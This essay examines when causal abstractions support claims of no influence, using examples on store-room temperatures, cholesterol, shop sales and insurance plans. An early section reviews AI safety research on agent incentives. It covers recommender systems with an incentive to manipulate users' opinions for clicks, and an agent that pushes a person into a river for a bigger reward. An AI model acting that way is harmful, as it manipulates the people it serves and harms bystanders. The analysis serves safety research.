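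### The same inference in AI safety

AI safety researchers use missing paths to argue that an AI system has no incentive to interfere with something. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies causal influence diagrams, causal graphs with special nodes for an agent's decision and its utility, the quantity the agent maximises. In one example, a recommendation system chooses posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect how often the user clicks. The designers want clicks, but they don't want the system to get them by making the user's opinions more extreme and therefore more predictable.

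Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive to describe this worry. The agent has such an incentive on a variable X if, for some decision d and every optimal policy π*,

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

Here pa is what the agent observes before it decides, and U is its total utility. U_{X_d} is the utility it would get if X took the value that decision d would give it, while everything else continued as under the policy. In the example, this is the number of clicks from a user who sees the posts the system actually chose but has the opinions that other posts would have produced. If the two expectations differ, the agent can gain or lose utility through its influence on the user's opinions.

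They prove that a diagram with a single decision permits such an incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. One half of the proof is a no-path argument. If no path leads from the decision to X, X has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X does not change the utility. In both cases U_{X_d} equals U, so there is no incentive. The other half shows only that when the path exists, some model with this graph has the incentive, and the system in question may not be that model.

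The result suggests that designers could reward the recommendation system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of for actual clicks. The diagram then has no path from the user's opinions to the utility, so it no longer shows an incentive to manipulate them.

However, Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictor must predict what the original user would click on, unaffected by the changes that earlier posts caused. Suppose the designers retrain it every week on recent clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, the opinions change the clicks, and the clicks change the predictor that determines the reward. This restores the path, and a diagram that still omits it is incomplete in the same way as the store-room model with the infrared lamps. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires known causal relationships, but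 point out that many of these follow directly from the designers' own choices, which puts the designers in a better position than the engineers were in. They also admit that relationships that change over time are difficult to express in causal diagrams.

Even when the diagram is correct, the conclusion is about incentives, not effects. In the redesigned system, an arrow still runs from the posts to the user's opinions, but no path runs from opinions to utility. The definition ignores side effects, so every optimal policy can push opinions in the same direction even though the agent has no incentive to do so. The criteria also had a narrow scope at first. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which also considers variables "we would prefer to be left alone", notes that existing work covered only one agent making one decision, and proposes a framework for extending it to several.

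Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, address the gap between incentives and effects. They call part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for that part and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. To keep the agent from using the delicate part as a means to an end, they train the agent on a modified objective. They calculate the reward for each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. No path then runs from the action through the delicate part to the reward.

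Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. The modified objective scores the agent as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. But when they gave this agent a 10% chance of a random action at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way.

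The path is missing only from the modified graph used for scoring. In the environment, the agent's action can still affect the person, so the missing path cannot show that the person will stay dry. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions chosen without any motive to influence it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

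Their second experiment uses an unstable environment, a simulated recommendation system in which users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The modified objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even recommending topics at random caused some drift. A single example can show that an environment is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues regard proving stability as an open challenge. Without an incentive, the agent is less likely to search for a dormant path, but it may still activate one by accident.

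### When a concept splits into several

Incentive criteria apply to a diagram whose nodes have already been chosen. Farquhar and colleagues concede that it is often unclear how to divide a real situation into nodes. AI safety researchers use the term model splintering for a related problem, in which a concept that was clear in a coarse model becomes ambiguous when someone moves to a finer one. For example, the ideal gas law treats "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" as a single state, but a more accurate law has to distinguish a litre of nitrogen from a litre of oxygen.

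Goals can also become ambiguous. Suppose the manager's rule is to keep the room at or below 30 °C, and somebody then installs a thermometer in each zone. The rule could now apply to the mean temperature, to every zone, or to zone 4 alone. The three versions agree in all the validated states. But the state (50, 10, 10, 10) violates only the every-zone version, while (10, 10, 10, 50) violates both the every-zone and zone 4 versions. The old model doesn't determine which version the manager meant, although the reason for the rule suggests the one about zone 4.

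Users' loyalty in the recommendation experiment could splinter in this way. Farquhar and colleagues do not treat it as delicate, because they see nothing wrong with a system that builds loyalty through good service. In the simulation, loyalty determines how often users of each type appear. But real users may return often because they like the service or because they find it hard to stop, and these are two realisations of the same high-level value. An agent that is free to increase loyalty can do so in either way. The graphical criterion cannot rule out the second way, because the diagram has only one node for both.

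One proposed safeguard is for an AI system to become more cautious, or ask a human, whenever its goal splinters. This could work well for a system that already has the finer model. It doesn't help the manager on Tuesday, because the room has entered a new state but the manager's model hasn't changed. The display shows a mean of 20, so the old rule gives a clear answer. The manager could notice the splintering only after someone had added the zones to the model, and even then would miss the infrared lamps until someone also added the temperature of the crates.

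### Would strong abstraction repair the argument?

Perhaps the store-room model was a poor abstraction, and a safety argument should require a strong abstraction, which allows every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart. This requirement would have caught the mistake, since the model with no arrow fails it. It also ensures coverage within the model's range. If zone temperatures range from 0 to 50, then A contains every setting of the four zones in every context, including settings that nobody foresaw.

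Some interventions, such as setting zone 1 alone to 10 °C, still have no counterpart, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. Whatever four temperatures result from that intervention, setting all four directly in the same context would give the same result in the low-level equation for the stock. The argument already covers setting all four, so its conclusion also holds for setting only some of them.

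The model that keeps z4 separate from the other three zones passes the test and supports a useful no-path claim. Its graph has an arrow from z4 to the stock and none from the mean of zones 1 to 3. That mean is 20 when the three zones are at (20, 20, 20) and when they are at (50, 5, 5). The manager can conclude that the difference between these combinations does not affect the stock, even if nobody has ever seen the second one.

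But the requirement can be impractical or impossible to meet. An engineer who knows the equations can prove that it holds, while one who relies on experiments would have to test 51⁴, or about 6.8 million, settings of the zones in whole degrees for each context. Some sensible models also fail the requirement because they contain high-level interventions that may not mean anything. Beckers and colleagues ask, for example, what it would mean under the ideal gas law to change a gas's temperature while keeping its pressure and volume constant.

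Even a strong abstraction does not show that the models are complete. Strong abstraction is a relation between two models, and it can hold exactly even if both omit the infrared lamps or both assume an intact lining. It also doesn't cover temperatures outside the modelled range, so it guarantees nothing about a fire in zone 1.

It also cannot ensure that the protected variable is fine-grained enough, and a careless modeller could pass the test by making that variable coarser. Suppose S recorded only whether the crates had burned. No temperature between 0 and 50 °C sets them alight, so the equation "S = 0" would be correct for every setting of the zones. The original model, with T as the mean of all four zones and no arrow to the stock, would then be a strong abstraction of the room. On Tuesday it would correctly give S = 0, even though the medicine in the crates fell to 40% of its potency.

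## One high-level value with several low-level realisations

A manager who asks the staff to set T to 20 has not said how warm each zone should be, and whether the stock survives may depend on the zone temperatures they choose. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call such an intervention ambiguous because fixing the high-level variable leaves the values of the underlying causes open. They illustrate this with a hypothetical example about cholesterol, which later papers on abstraction have often reused.

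### Total cholesterol

In the example, total cholesterol depends on HDL cholesterol, which tends to prevent heart disease, and LDL cholesterol, which tends to cause it. Each can be low or high, and the total is medium when exactly one is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

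Of the population, 20% have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, which makes the overall risk about 0.48. Suppose a drug brings everyone's total cholesterol to medium. The risk falls to 0.1 if the drug makes HDL high and LDL low, but rises to 0.8 if it makes HDL low and LDL high.

A treatment that affects patients differently can give any average risk between 0.1 and 0.8. Suppose four in every seven patients end up with high HDL and the other three with high LDL. Their average risk is (4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.8)/7 = 0.4, the same as for people with low total cholesterol. A researcher who compares low with medium totals would see no effect and might leave out the arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease. Yet raising the total from low to medium in this way changes every patient's risk, from 0.4 to either 0.1 or 0.8. These opposing effects occur in different patients and cancel only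 in the average, whereas the effects of two cancelling paths offset each other within one individual.

Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in a randomised trial would indicate that the result depended on how the treatment changed total cholesterol. The trial would produce a single number, and a trial of a different drug might produce a very different one. They consider it more honest to report the whole range of possible effects, to put a probability on each combination of HDL and LDL, or to answer "can't tell".

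The same ambiguity can produce a false claim of no influence. In the example, HDL also causes a condition called Disease 1, and LDL causes Disease 2. Suppose researchers measure total cholesterol, heart disease, Disease 1 and Disease 2, but don't know about HDL and LDL. They find that Diseases 1 and 2 are each correlated with total cholesterol but independent of each other. If total cholesterol caused Disease 1, whatever connects Disease 2 to total cholesterol would also connect Disease 2 to Disease 1, and the two diseases would be correlated. So the researchers conclude that total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1.

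But raising a patient's total cholesterol from low to medium by raising HDL increases the risk of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9. The researchers had assumed that it makes no difference how one sets the total. When Spirtes and Scheines drop that assumption, their answer for the effect of total cholesterol on Disease 1 changes from "none" to "can't tell".

A sum of several causes can still be a good variable for some effects, even if it isn't for others. If both ways of reaching a medium total gave a heart disease risk of 0.3, setting the total to medium would have a determinate effect on heart disease. Its effect on Disease 1 would still depend on which way the total was reached. Methods that infer causes from data usually rule out numerical coincidences, much as Galles and Pearl do when they assume stability. Under that assumption, the total could never have a determinate effect, because the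 two risks would have to be exactly equal. Spirtes and Scheines therefore relax it.

### Confounding that depends on the realisation

A relation between two variables is confounded if predicting the effect of an intervention from records of how they vary together gives the wrong result, typically because the variables share a cause. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for aggregated variables, whether the relation is confounded depends on how someone intervenes as well as on the system itself.

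They attach to each high-level intervention a probability distribution over low-level states, all of which have the required high-level value. "Set X to x" then has a definite effect, and they can compare two distributions of the outcome Y:

- P(Y | X = x), for the occasions in the records when X happened to be x
- P(Y | do(X = x)), for the occasions when somebody set X to x by the chosen method

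The high-level relation is confounded if the two differ for some x.

One of their examples concerns two identical shops, A and B, which sell the same two products. Let the prices be 10 and 2, and let the numbers sold, X1 and X2, vary independently and by equal amounts. Total sales are Q = X1 + X2 and revenue is R = 10X1 + 2X2. Both owners want to know how revenue depends on total sales.

The owner of shop A sets Q to a target by picking X1 and X2 at random from the combinations that normally occur at that total. An additional sale is then equally likely to be of either product, so it adds 6 to revenue on average. With general prices α1 and α2 and variances σ1² and σ2², it adds (α1σ1² + α2σ2²)/(σ1² + σ2²). A regression of revenue on total sales in the shop's records gives the same value, so the relation is unconfounded.

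The owner of shop B leaves sales of product 1 alone and adjusts the advertising for product 2 until total sales reach the target. Every additional sale is therefore of product 2 and adds only 2 to revenue. We can write revenue as R = 2Q + 8X1. In the records, days with a high X1 also tend to have a high Q, so the term 8X1 makes total sales look more valuable than they are under this method. An additional sale appears to add 6 in the records but adds only 2 under the intervention, so the relation is confounded even though the low-level model contains no common cause of sales and revenue.

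If product 2 were a free sample, B's experiment would show that total sales had no influence on revenue. The owner could draw a graph without an arrow from Q to R, and it would be correct as long as B changed the total only by giving away more or fewer samples.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose the shops also sell both products at a promotional price of 1, and everyone who buys a product on promotion also buys one at full price. The promotion increases full-price sales and brings in revenue of its own, so it is a genuine common cause. In the records, each additional full-price sale goes with 7 more in revenue, of which 1 comes from the promotion. An owner who increases full-price sales without a promotion, and splits the increase equally between the two products, gains only 6 per sale. But if five in every eight additional sales are of the dearer product, the gain is 5/8 × 10 + 3/8 × 2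 = 7, the same as in the records.

The averages now match the records. If sales are normally distributed and the split between products varies by the right amount, the whole distribution of revenue matches too, and the high-level relation is unconfounded despite the low-level common cause. Zhu and colleagues show that this is possible only if prices differ enough. If both products cost 6 at full price, every split yields 6 per sale, so no choice of method can produce 7.

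Zhu and colleagues recommend shop A's method when nothing better is known, and call it the natural realisation. It draws low-level states from their usual distribution given the high-level value, and they prove that it keeps the high-level relation unconfounded whenever the low-level relation is unconfounded. In the cholesterol example, 12% of the population have high HDL and low LDL, and 32% have low HDL and high LDL, so the natural realisation of a medium total mixes the two in a ratio of 3 to 8. The risk of heart disease is then about 0.61. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on the context, and a population with more high-HDL people would have a lower risk.

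The natural realisation does not help with an unforeseen state. In the engineers' records of the store room, every state with T = 20 is well mixed. The distribution taken from those records gives (10, 10, 10, 50) a probability of zero and predicts sound stock with certainty.

### The abstract invariance condition

Cholesterol and the store room both violate a requirement that Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the abstract invariance condition. Informally, two low-level values may share a high-level value only if they have the same effects downstream. They state it for constructive abstraction maps. For all low-level states v and v′ with τ(v) = τ(v′), every context u and every group i of low-level variables:

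τ_i(f_i(v, u)) = τ_i(f_i(v′, u))

Here f_i denotes the low-level equations of the variables in group i, and τ_i is the part of the abstraction map that summarises the group. The summarised results must be the same whether the equations take their inputs from v or from v′. Monday's and Tuesday's temperatures fail this test because they have the same T but give different values of S.

Without this condition, a high-level equation would have to return two results for one input. Xia and Bareinboim note that people who apply abstractions generally assume the condition holds, although it is hard to check because they rarely know the true low-level model. Techniques that compress data discard information by design, and they violate the condition whenever some of that information matters downstream.

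Xia and Bareinboim use health plans to illustrate the problem. Two insurance companies offer three plans, of which plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. An insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, but 0.1 under plan 2. The first company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, and the second sells plan 2 four times as often as plan 1. A data scientist who records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive cannot say how choosing a cheap plan affects the chance of approval, because that chance could be 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which cheap plan is chosen.

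Their solution, a projected abstraction, splits the plan variable into a part that the high-level model keeps (cheap or expensive) and a part that it loses (which cheap plan). The lost part becomes an exogenous variable, and the equation for approval takes both parts as inputs. Choosing a cheap plan then means drawing plan 1 or plan 2 at random, in their usual proportions given the variables that influence the choice of plan. For customers of the first company, the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For customers of the second, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

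Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model built this way gives the same answers as the low-level model to every causal question expressible in high-level terms, as long as we read each high-level intervention as a random choice among its low-level realisations. This gives lossy abstractions a sound mathematical basis, but it does not recover the information they lose. The high-level model gives a customer a 74% chance of approval, when each customer's chance is either 90% or 10%, depending on a detail that the model treats as random.

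### When the high-level graph needs more arrows

In the insurance example, the low-level graph is company → plan → approval. It has no direct arrow from company to approval, so if we fix which of the three plans a customer has, the company makes no difference. But if we fix only whether the plan is "cheap" or "expensive", the company still makes a difference. Customers with cheap plans have a 74% chance of approval at one company and a 26% chance at the other. The high-level graph therefore needs an additional arrow from company to approval.

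Xia and Bareinboim give three rules for such corrections. Let X be a high-level variable that violates the invariance condition, so that some values of X lump together low-level values with different effects.

- If Z → X → Y, add an arrow from Z to Y.
- If Z and X share an unmeasured cause and X → Y, mark an unmeasured common cause of Z and Y, and another of X and Y.
- If X → Z and X → Y, mark an unmeasured common cause of Z and Y.

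They apply the rules repeatedly, because adding one connection may require adding others. They prove that the final graph represents exactly the constraints that hold among the high-level variables.

Xia and Bareinboim tested the correction in an experiment with images. A digit from 0 to 9 determines a coloured picture of that digit, and the picture determines a label for its colour. They reduced the picture to a single value, light or dark, and trained neural networks to predict the label for a given digit when somebody sets the shade. The network that used the uncorrected graph could not learn the right answer, even with more data. The error of the network that used the corrected graph fell as the number of samples grew, and was lower than that of a network that used the full pictures.

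The rules add a directed arrow from Z to Y only where a path Z → X → Y already exists, so they never create a directed path between two variables that had none. A claim that no directed path leads from Z to Y therefore still holds after the correction, provided the uncorrected graph contains every arrow that the low-level model implies.

Claims that rely on blocking a path are less secure. Suppose the staff can heat the store room with either the four heaters or a single stove in zone 4, and the engineers draw the graph heating method → T → stock. The graph needs another arrow directly from heating method to stock, because T violates the invariance condition. When it is 10 °C outside, four heaters that add 10 degrees each give (20, 20, 20, 20), and a stove that adds 40 degrees to zone 4 gives (10, 10, 10, 50). T is 20 in both cases, but the effect on the stock can differ, so the manager can't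 assume that the choice of method doesn't matter as long as the staff keep T at 20.

Zhu and colleagues offer a test for such an arrow that uses only high-level records. If heating method and stock are independent among days with the same value of T, the simple chain is adequate for natural interventions. Otherwise, the chain needs the extra arrow. The manager could run this test, but would learn something from it only if the records included days when the staff had used the stove.

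The rules also cannot correct the engineers' original diagram. Each rule applies only when an arrow leaves the ambiguous variable, and no arrow leaves T in that diagram. The engineers started from their test results, but Xia and Bareinboim start from the low-level graph, where the arrow from z4 to S would become an arrow from T to S.

### Repairing the store-room model

An arrow from T to the stock would make the graph less misleading, but it would not repair the model, because no function of T can predict the outcome at T = 20. Most other values have the same problem. If every zone is between 0 and 50 °C, z4 cannot exceed 30 when T is 7.5 or less and must exceed 30 when T is above 45, but either outcome is possible for any value in between.

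One repair is to add a variable, such as the spread r, which is the largest difference between any zone and the mean. Since z4 is at most T + r, the stock is safe whenever T + r is 30 or less. The engineers could instead record z4 itself.

| High-level variables | (20, 20, 20, 20) | (50, 10, 10, 10) | (10, 10, 10, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell |
| T and r | sound | can't tell | can't tell |
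| T and z4 | sound | sound | spoiled |

The spread is 30 degrees in both of the last two states, so a manager who relied on it would have to inspect the stock even when only zone 1 was hot. But the spread would still work if someone moved the stock to another zone. Recording z4 gives a definite answer in every case, but only while the stock stays where it is.

Even z4 is a summary, because the temperature varies within zone 4. A zone at 28 °C might contain a shelf at 35 °C. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a forum post about the work of Rubenstein and colleagues, similarly points out that HDL and LDL each correspond to a vast number of atomic configurations, and that we accept them as variables because the differences between configurations do not seem to change the effect on heart disease. If the engineers replace T with z4, they still have to assume that unmeasured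 temperature differences do not matter, but this assumption is weaker, and they could test it by moving a thermometer around the zone.

The other repair keeps T and adds an explicit probability distribution over its realisations. If the staff use the stove on one in a hundred of the days when T is 20, then in the high-level model "T = 20" spoils the stock with probability 0.01. An insurer with thousands of similar rooms might want this figure, but the owner of the stock in one room would benefit more from knowing whether the staff are using the stove today.

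Someone also has to choose the distribution. Beckers and colleagues use one to average the error of an approximate abstraction, but Zhu and colleagues object that practitioners would struggle to agree on the weights when there are so many possible low-level interventions. Choosing a weight is even harder for a realisation that nobody foresaw. The engineers could reserve some probability for unfamiliar temperature patterns, but they would have no records to estimate it from.

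### Conditional irrelevance

Philosophers of science have come to the same problem by asking when an explanation can leave out low-level detail. Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018) discusses a pigeon that pecks at red targets. The exact shade makes a difference in one sense, because changing a scarlet target to blue stops the pecking. But if the target stays red, changing its shade from scarlet to crimson has no effect.

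Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. Low-level variables L are irrelevant to an outcome E, given a high-level variable H, if three things are true:

- Some interventions on H change E.
- Some interventions on L change E.
- While an intervention holds H at a fixed value, no intervention on L that is compatible with this value changes E.

This is close to the abstract invariance condition for a single outcome. Woodward stresses that this condition is much stronger than multiple realisability, which only requires that a high-level value has several realisations. Irrelevance also depends on the outcome. Given T, the zone temperatures still matter to the stock, but not to the total heat lost through an evenly insulated roof.

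Woodward also compares two definitions of causation that lead to different conclusions about the engineers' diagram. Under the weaker one, X causes Y if at least one intervention on X would change Y. Under the stricter one, X must have two values such that every intervention that takes X from one to the other changes Y in the same way. He regards both as reasonable ways to make ordinary causal language more precise.

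The choice of definition does matter for a protected variable, however. When T is between 15 and 25, each of its values is compatible with both sound and spoiled stock, so no change of T within that range has a uniform effect. T therefore does not cause spoilage on the stricter definition, and the missing arrow is correct, but T does cause it on the less demanding definition, as Tuesday's state shows. The owner needs to know that no way of changing T can spoil the stock, and "T does not cause spoilage" means this only on the less demanding definition.

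In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies (2009) examine the exclusion principle from the philosophy of mind. Under this principle, if a physical state is enough to produce an action, a mental state that depends on that physical state cannot also cause the action. They reply that a cause must make a difference: the effect would occur if the cause were present and would not occur if it were absent. By this test, when a pigeon trained to peck at red targets pecks at a scarlet one, the target's redness causes the pecking but its being scarlet does not, because the pigeon might still peck at a target of another shade of red. They conclude that the exclusion principle is true in some cases and false in others.

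Woodward reports that List and Menzies call a high-level causal relation realisation-insensitive if it survives changes in its low-level realisation. They hold that the high level is the right one for a causal explanation if and only if the relation is insensitive in this sense. In the store room, this would favour explaining the spoiled stock by z4 and not by T. Woodward agrees that insensitivity is important but denies that a true high-level causal claim makes the low-level one false. On his view, the scarlet target can cause the pecking too. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, complains that List and Menzies put too much weight on the distinction between realisation-sensitive and realisation-insensitive properties.

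A more practical objection is that low-level details usually matter in at least some realisations. Woodward concedes that complete irrelevance may not be common. Even for a gas, he says it is almost but not quite true that the positions and momenta of the molecules stop mattering once we know thermodynamic variables such as temperature. A critic could therefore say that every high-level causal claim implicitly covers only a limited range of realisations, and that we are not justified in applying it to a new realisation.

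One reply is that irrelevance can be useful even when it is partial. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, allows that some low-level details matter while others do not. As long as the store room is well mixed, the remaining differences between its zones have no effect on whether the stock spoils, so the manager can ignore a great deal of detail.

This seems right for explaining what has already happened. If the room stayed well mixed all winter, the manager can cite the moderate mean temperature to explain why the stock is sound, without mentioning the individual zones. To predict the effect of an unfamiliar state, the manager also needs a reason to believe that the state falls within the range.

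Sometimes the system itself determines how the low-level states are distributed for a given high-level value. Zhu and colleagues mention that for a gas in equilibrium, the distribution of molecular states at a given pressure is the same whether somebody has observed the pressure or set it. The store room doesn't work this way, because its zones stay at whatever temperatures the heaters give them. A fan could change that if it were powerful enough to keep every zone within 2 degrees of the mean. The manager could then rely on a T of 20 while the fan was running, whether the heat came from the four heaters or from the stove.

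## Approximate abstraction: average error and worst-case error

A weaker fan might keep every zone within 2 degrees of the mean on 999 days out of 1,000 and leave zone 4 dangerously hot on the remaining day. Under exact abstraction, that one day is enough to reject the model with no arrow from T to the stock. Approximate abstraction replaces this pass-or-fail test with a number, the abstraction error, which measures how far apart the two sides of the commuting condition are. Each combination of context and intervention has its own distance. The harmful state may barely affect the error if we average these distances, but it can determine the error if we take the largest.

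### Three ways to combine the distances

For a context u and an allowed low-level intervention i, write

e(u, i) = d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)))

where d is a distance between high-level states. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of d to the modeller, because researchers who look at the same data may care about different variables. This choice matters in the store room. With the ordinary Euclidean distance, a model that gets T wrong by 2 degrees and the stock right scores 2, while a model that gets T right and the stock wrong scores only 1. We will therefore ignore T, and let d be 1 if the prediction about the stock is wrong and 0 if it is right.

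Beckers and colleagues then define three versions of the error:

- Worst case: the maximum of e(u, i) over all contexts u and all allowed interventions i.
- Expectation over contexts: the maximum over i of Σ_u P(u) e(u, i), where P(u) is the probability of context u.
- Expectation over contexts and realisations: the maximum over high-level interventions j of Σ_u P(u) Σ_i P(i | j) e(u, i).

In the last formula, the intervention distribution P(i | j) gives the probability that someone who carries out the high-level intervention j does so through the low-level intervention i. In all three versions, the modeller uses the permitted map τ_U between contexts that makes the error smallest. If the worst-case error is 0, the high-level model is an exact τ-abstraction.

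Suppose first that nobody sets the zones directly. The dials produce (10, 10, 10, 50) on one day in 1,000 and well-mixed temperatures on all other days. Now suppose instead that the staff do set the zones. When they set T to 20, they choose (10, 10, 10, 50) one time in 1,000 and a well-mixed setting otherwise.

| Version of the error | Dials produce the hot zone | Staff produce the hot zone |
|---|---|---|
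| Worst case | 1 | 1 |
| Expectation over contexts | 0.001 | 1 |
| Expectation over contexts and realisations | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Averaging over contexts does not reduce the error when the staff produce the hot zone. Setting the zones to (10, 10, 10, 50) spoils the stock regardless of the dial settings and the weather, so the error is 1 in every context. The average error falls to 0.001 only when we also average over the ways of setting T to 20.

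Beckers and colleagues also mention a version for people who worry about serious mistakes but not small ones. It measures the probability that the distance is at least some threshold β. Suppose one model overstates the potency of every batch of medicine by 0.06 percentage points, while another overstates one batch in 1,000 by 60 points and gets the rest right. Both have an expected error of 0.06 points. If β is 20 points, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 0.001.

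Later papers differ over whether to average over interventions as well. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) keeps the maximum over a chosen set of interventions. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) is about replacing computationally demanding simulations with simpler models. It takes an expectation over interventions because policymakers often prefer some interventions to others, for reasons such as cost. If the staff set T to 20 on one occasion in ten, and used well-mixed settings to set it to other values the rest of the time, averaging over interventions would lower the store-room error from 0.001 to 0.0001.

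A low error doesn't make a model useful, whichever version of the error we use. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives an example in which a laboratory compares a high-level model whose error is about 0.385 with a single-state model. The single-state model has an error of 0 because it makes no predictions that could be wrong.

### The case for discounting rare realisations

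Beckers and colleagues justify the intervention distribution with a room much like ours. When we set a room to 70 °F, they say, we don't generally consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest to get that average. They argue that the whole point of an abstraction is often to exclude such rare boundary cases, as when we take the ideal gas law to apply only to gases in equilibrium. They acknowledge that ambiguous manipulations can cause trouble when we know nothing more about them, but say we often know something about the mechanism. If the heater has a fan, for instance, the heat will most likely spread fairly evenly.

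Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, also weight realisations by their probability. One of their examples is heating a gas by giving a single molecule an absurdly high velocity. Rubenstein and colleagues could remove that intervention from the allowed set, but their framework cannot represent that some of the remaining ways of heating the gas are more probable than others. With weights, the error depends on which interventions people actually make. If doctors change total cholesterol only through a few diets with similar effects on HDL and LDL, a model based on the total can have a small error, even though its error would be large if they used every possible diet.

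However, an intervention distribution covers only allowed interventions. Beckers and colleagues require P(i | j) to be positive exactly when i is an allowed intervention that translates as j. The engineers allowed only well-mixed settings, so (10, 10, 10, 50) has probability 0, and the expected error of their model is 0. The worst-case error is also 0, because the maximum is taken over the same allowed interventions. Taking the worst case therefore protects the manager only against realisations in the allowed set, including those considered improbable.

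### Averaging first or comparing first

Rischel and Weichwald average over realisations at an earlier step than Beckers and colleagues do. They combine all the realisations of a high-level intervention into one distribution of outcomes, then use the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare it with the distribution that the high-level model predicts. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two distributions an outcome is drawn from, the distance is the square root of the number of bits of information the outcome gives about the toss. It is 0 if the distributions are the same, and 1 if the outcome always reveals which one it came from.

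If the staff spoil the stock one time in 1,000 and the model predicts sound stock every time, the distance is about 0.022. Changing the model so that "set T to 20" spoils the stock with probability 0.001 would reduce the distance to 0, but the model still wouldn't identify which settings spoil the stock. Beckers and colleagues compare individual states, and by their measure the change makes the model slightly worse. The predicted spoilage almost never coincides with actual spoilage, so the expected error rises from 0.001 to about 0.002.

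Rischel and Weichwald object to the method of Beckers and colleagues because it requires a distance between high-level states. Choosing that distance takes detailed knowledge of what the model is for, and anyone with that knowledge could judge the model directly by the actions it would lead to. The objection is reasonable for a general-purpose model but weaker for a protected variable, because somebody has already decided which outcome matters most.

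Their main concern is simplifying a model in several steps. In their example, two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, affect the temperature of a room. A modeller first deletes the arrow from the second air conditioner to the temperature, and later deletes the arrow from the first. They measure each step with both machines at setting 100, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of how much two distributions differ. The first deletion gives a divergence of 0.22 and the second gives 0.39, both fairly small. But the divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52, more than twice the sum. The temperature is above the lowest point of its scale 39% of the time in the original model and hardly ever in the final one.

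This example matters for no-path claims because a modeller produces such a claim by deleting arrows that each seem unimportant. Rischel and Weichwald show that the total divergence can be as large as we like even when the divergence at each step is as small as we like. They also prove that, with the Jensen–Shannon distance, the total error never exceeds the sum of the errors at each step. In the example, the two deletions give errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37. Someone who deletes ten arrows can therefore add up the ten errors to get an upper limit on the total error, provided that the weights on the realisations are right at every step.

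### When the probabilities change

An expected error of 0.001 describes the conditions under which somebody estimated it. Let P be the distribution over low-level states in those conditions, and Q the distribution today. Let e(s) be the error in state s, which lies between 0 and 1. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of states B:

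TV(P, Q) = max over B of |P(B) − Q(B)|

The expected error then satisfies

E_Q[e] ≤ E_P[e] + TV(P, Q).

To prove this, we write the change in expected error as the sum of (Q(s) − P(s)) e(s) over all states s. Dropping the states that are less likely under Q than under P cannot lower the sum, because their terms are zero or negative. In the remaining states e(s) is at most 1, so the sum is at most the total increase in their probability. That increase is the difference between the probabilities that Q and P assign to one set of states, so it cannot exceed TV(P, Q).

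Suppose a heater fault raises the probability of the state (10, 10, 10, 50) from 0.001 to 0.05 and lowers the total probability of well-mixed states by the same amount. The total variation distance is 0.049, so the expected error is at most 0.001 + 0.049 = 0.05, which is also its exact value here. If the room instead moves from one well-mixed state to another on half of all days, the distance is 0.5, but the expected error stays at 0.001. The bound, now 0.501, is still correct but far too high.

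The bound is uninformative for a state outside the old support, meaning one to which P gives no probability. The engineers' records contain only well-mixed states, so their expected error is 0. If the room is now certain to be at (10, 10, 10, 50), the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is 0 + 1 = 1, which is already the largest possible error. The bound would also be 1 if the room had moved to (20, 20, 19, 21) and the engineers had never recorded that combination, because total variation depends only on how much probability has moved, not on how far the new state is from the old ones.

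### Distributionally robust abstractions

In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) use a measure of the change that takes distance into account to learn abstraction maps that keep working when conditions change. They define an environment as a distribution over a model's exogenous variables, which represent noise, or whatever the model's equations leave unexplained. They require the two models to agree in a chosen set of environments, for a chosen set of interventions. They consider the single environment of an exact transformation too weak a test, and the full range that a uniform transformation covers impossible to learn from data.

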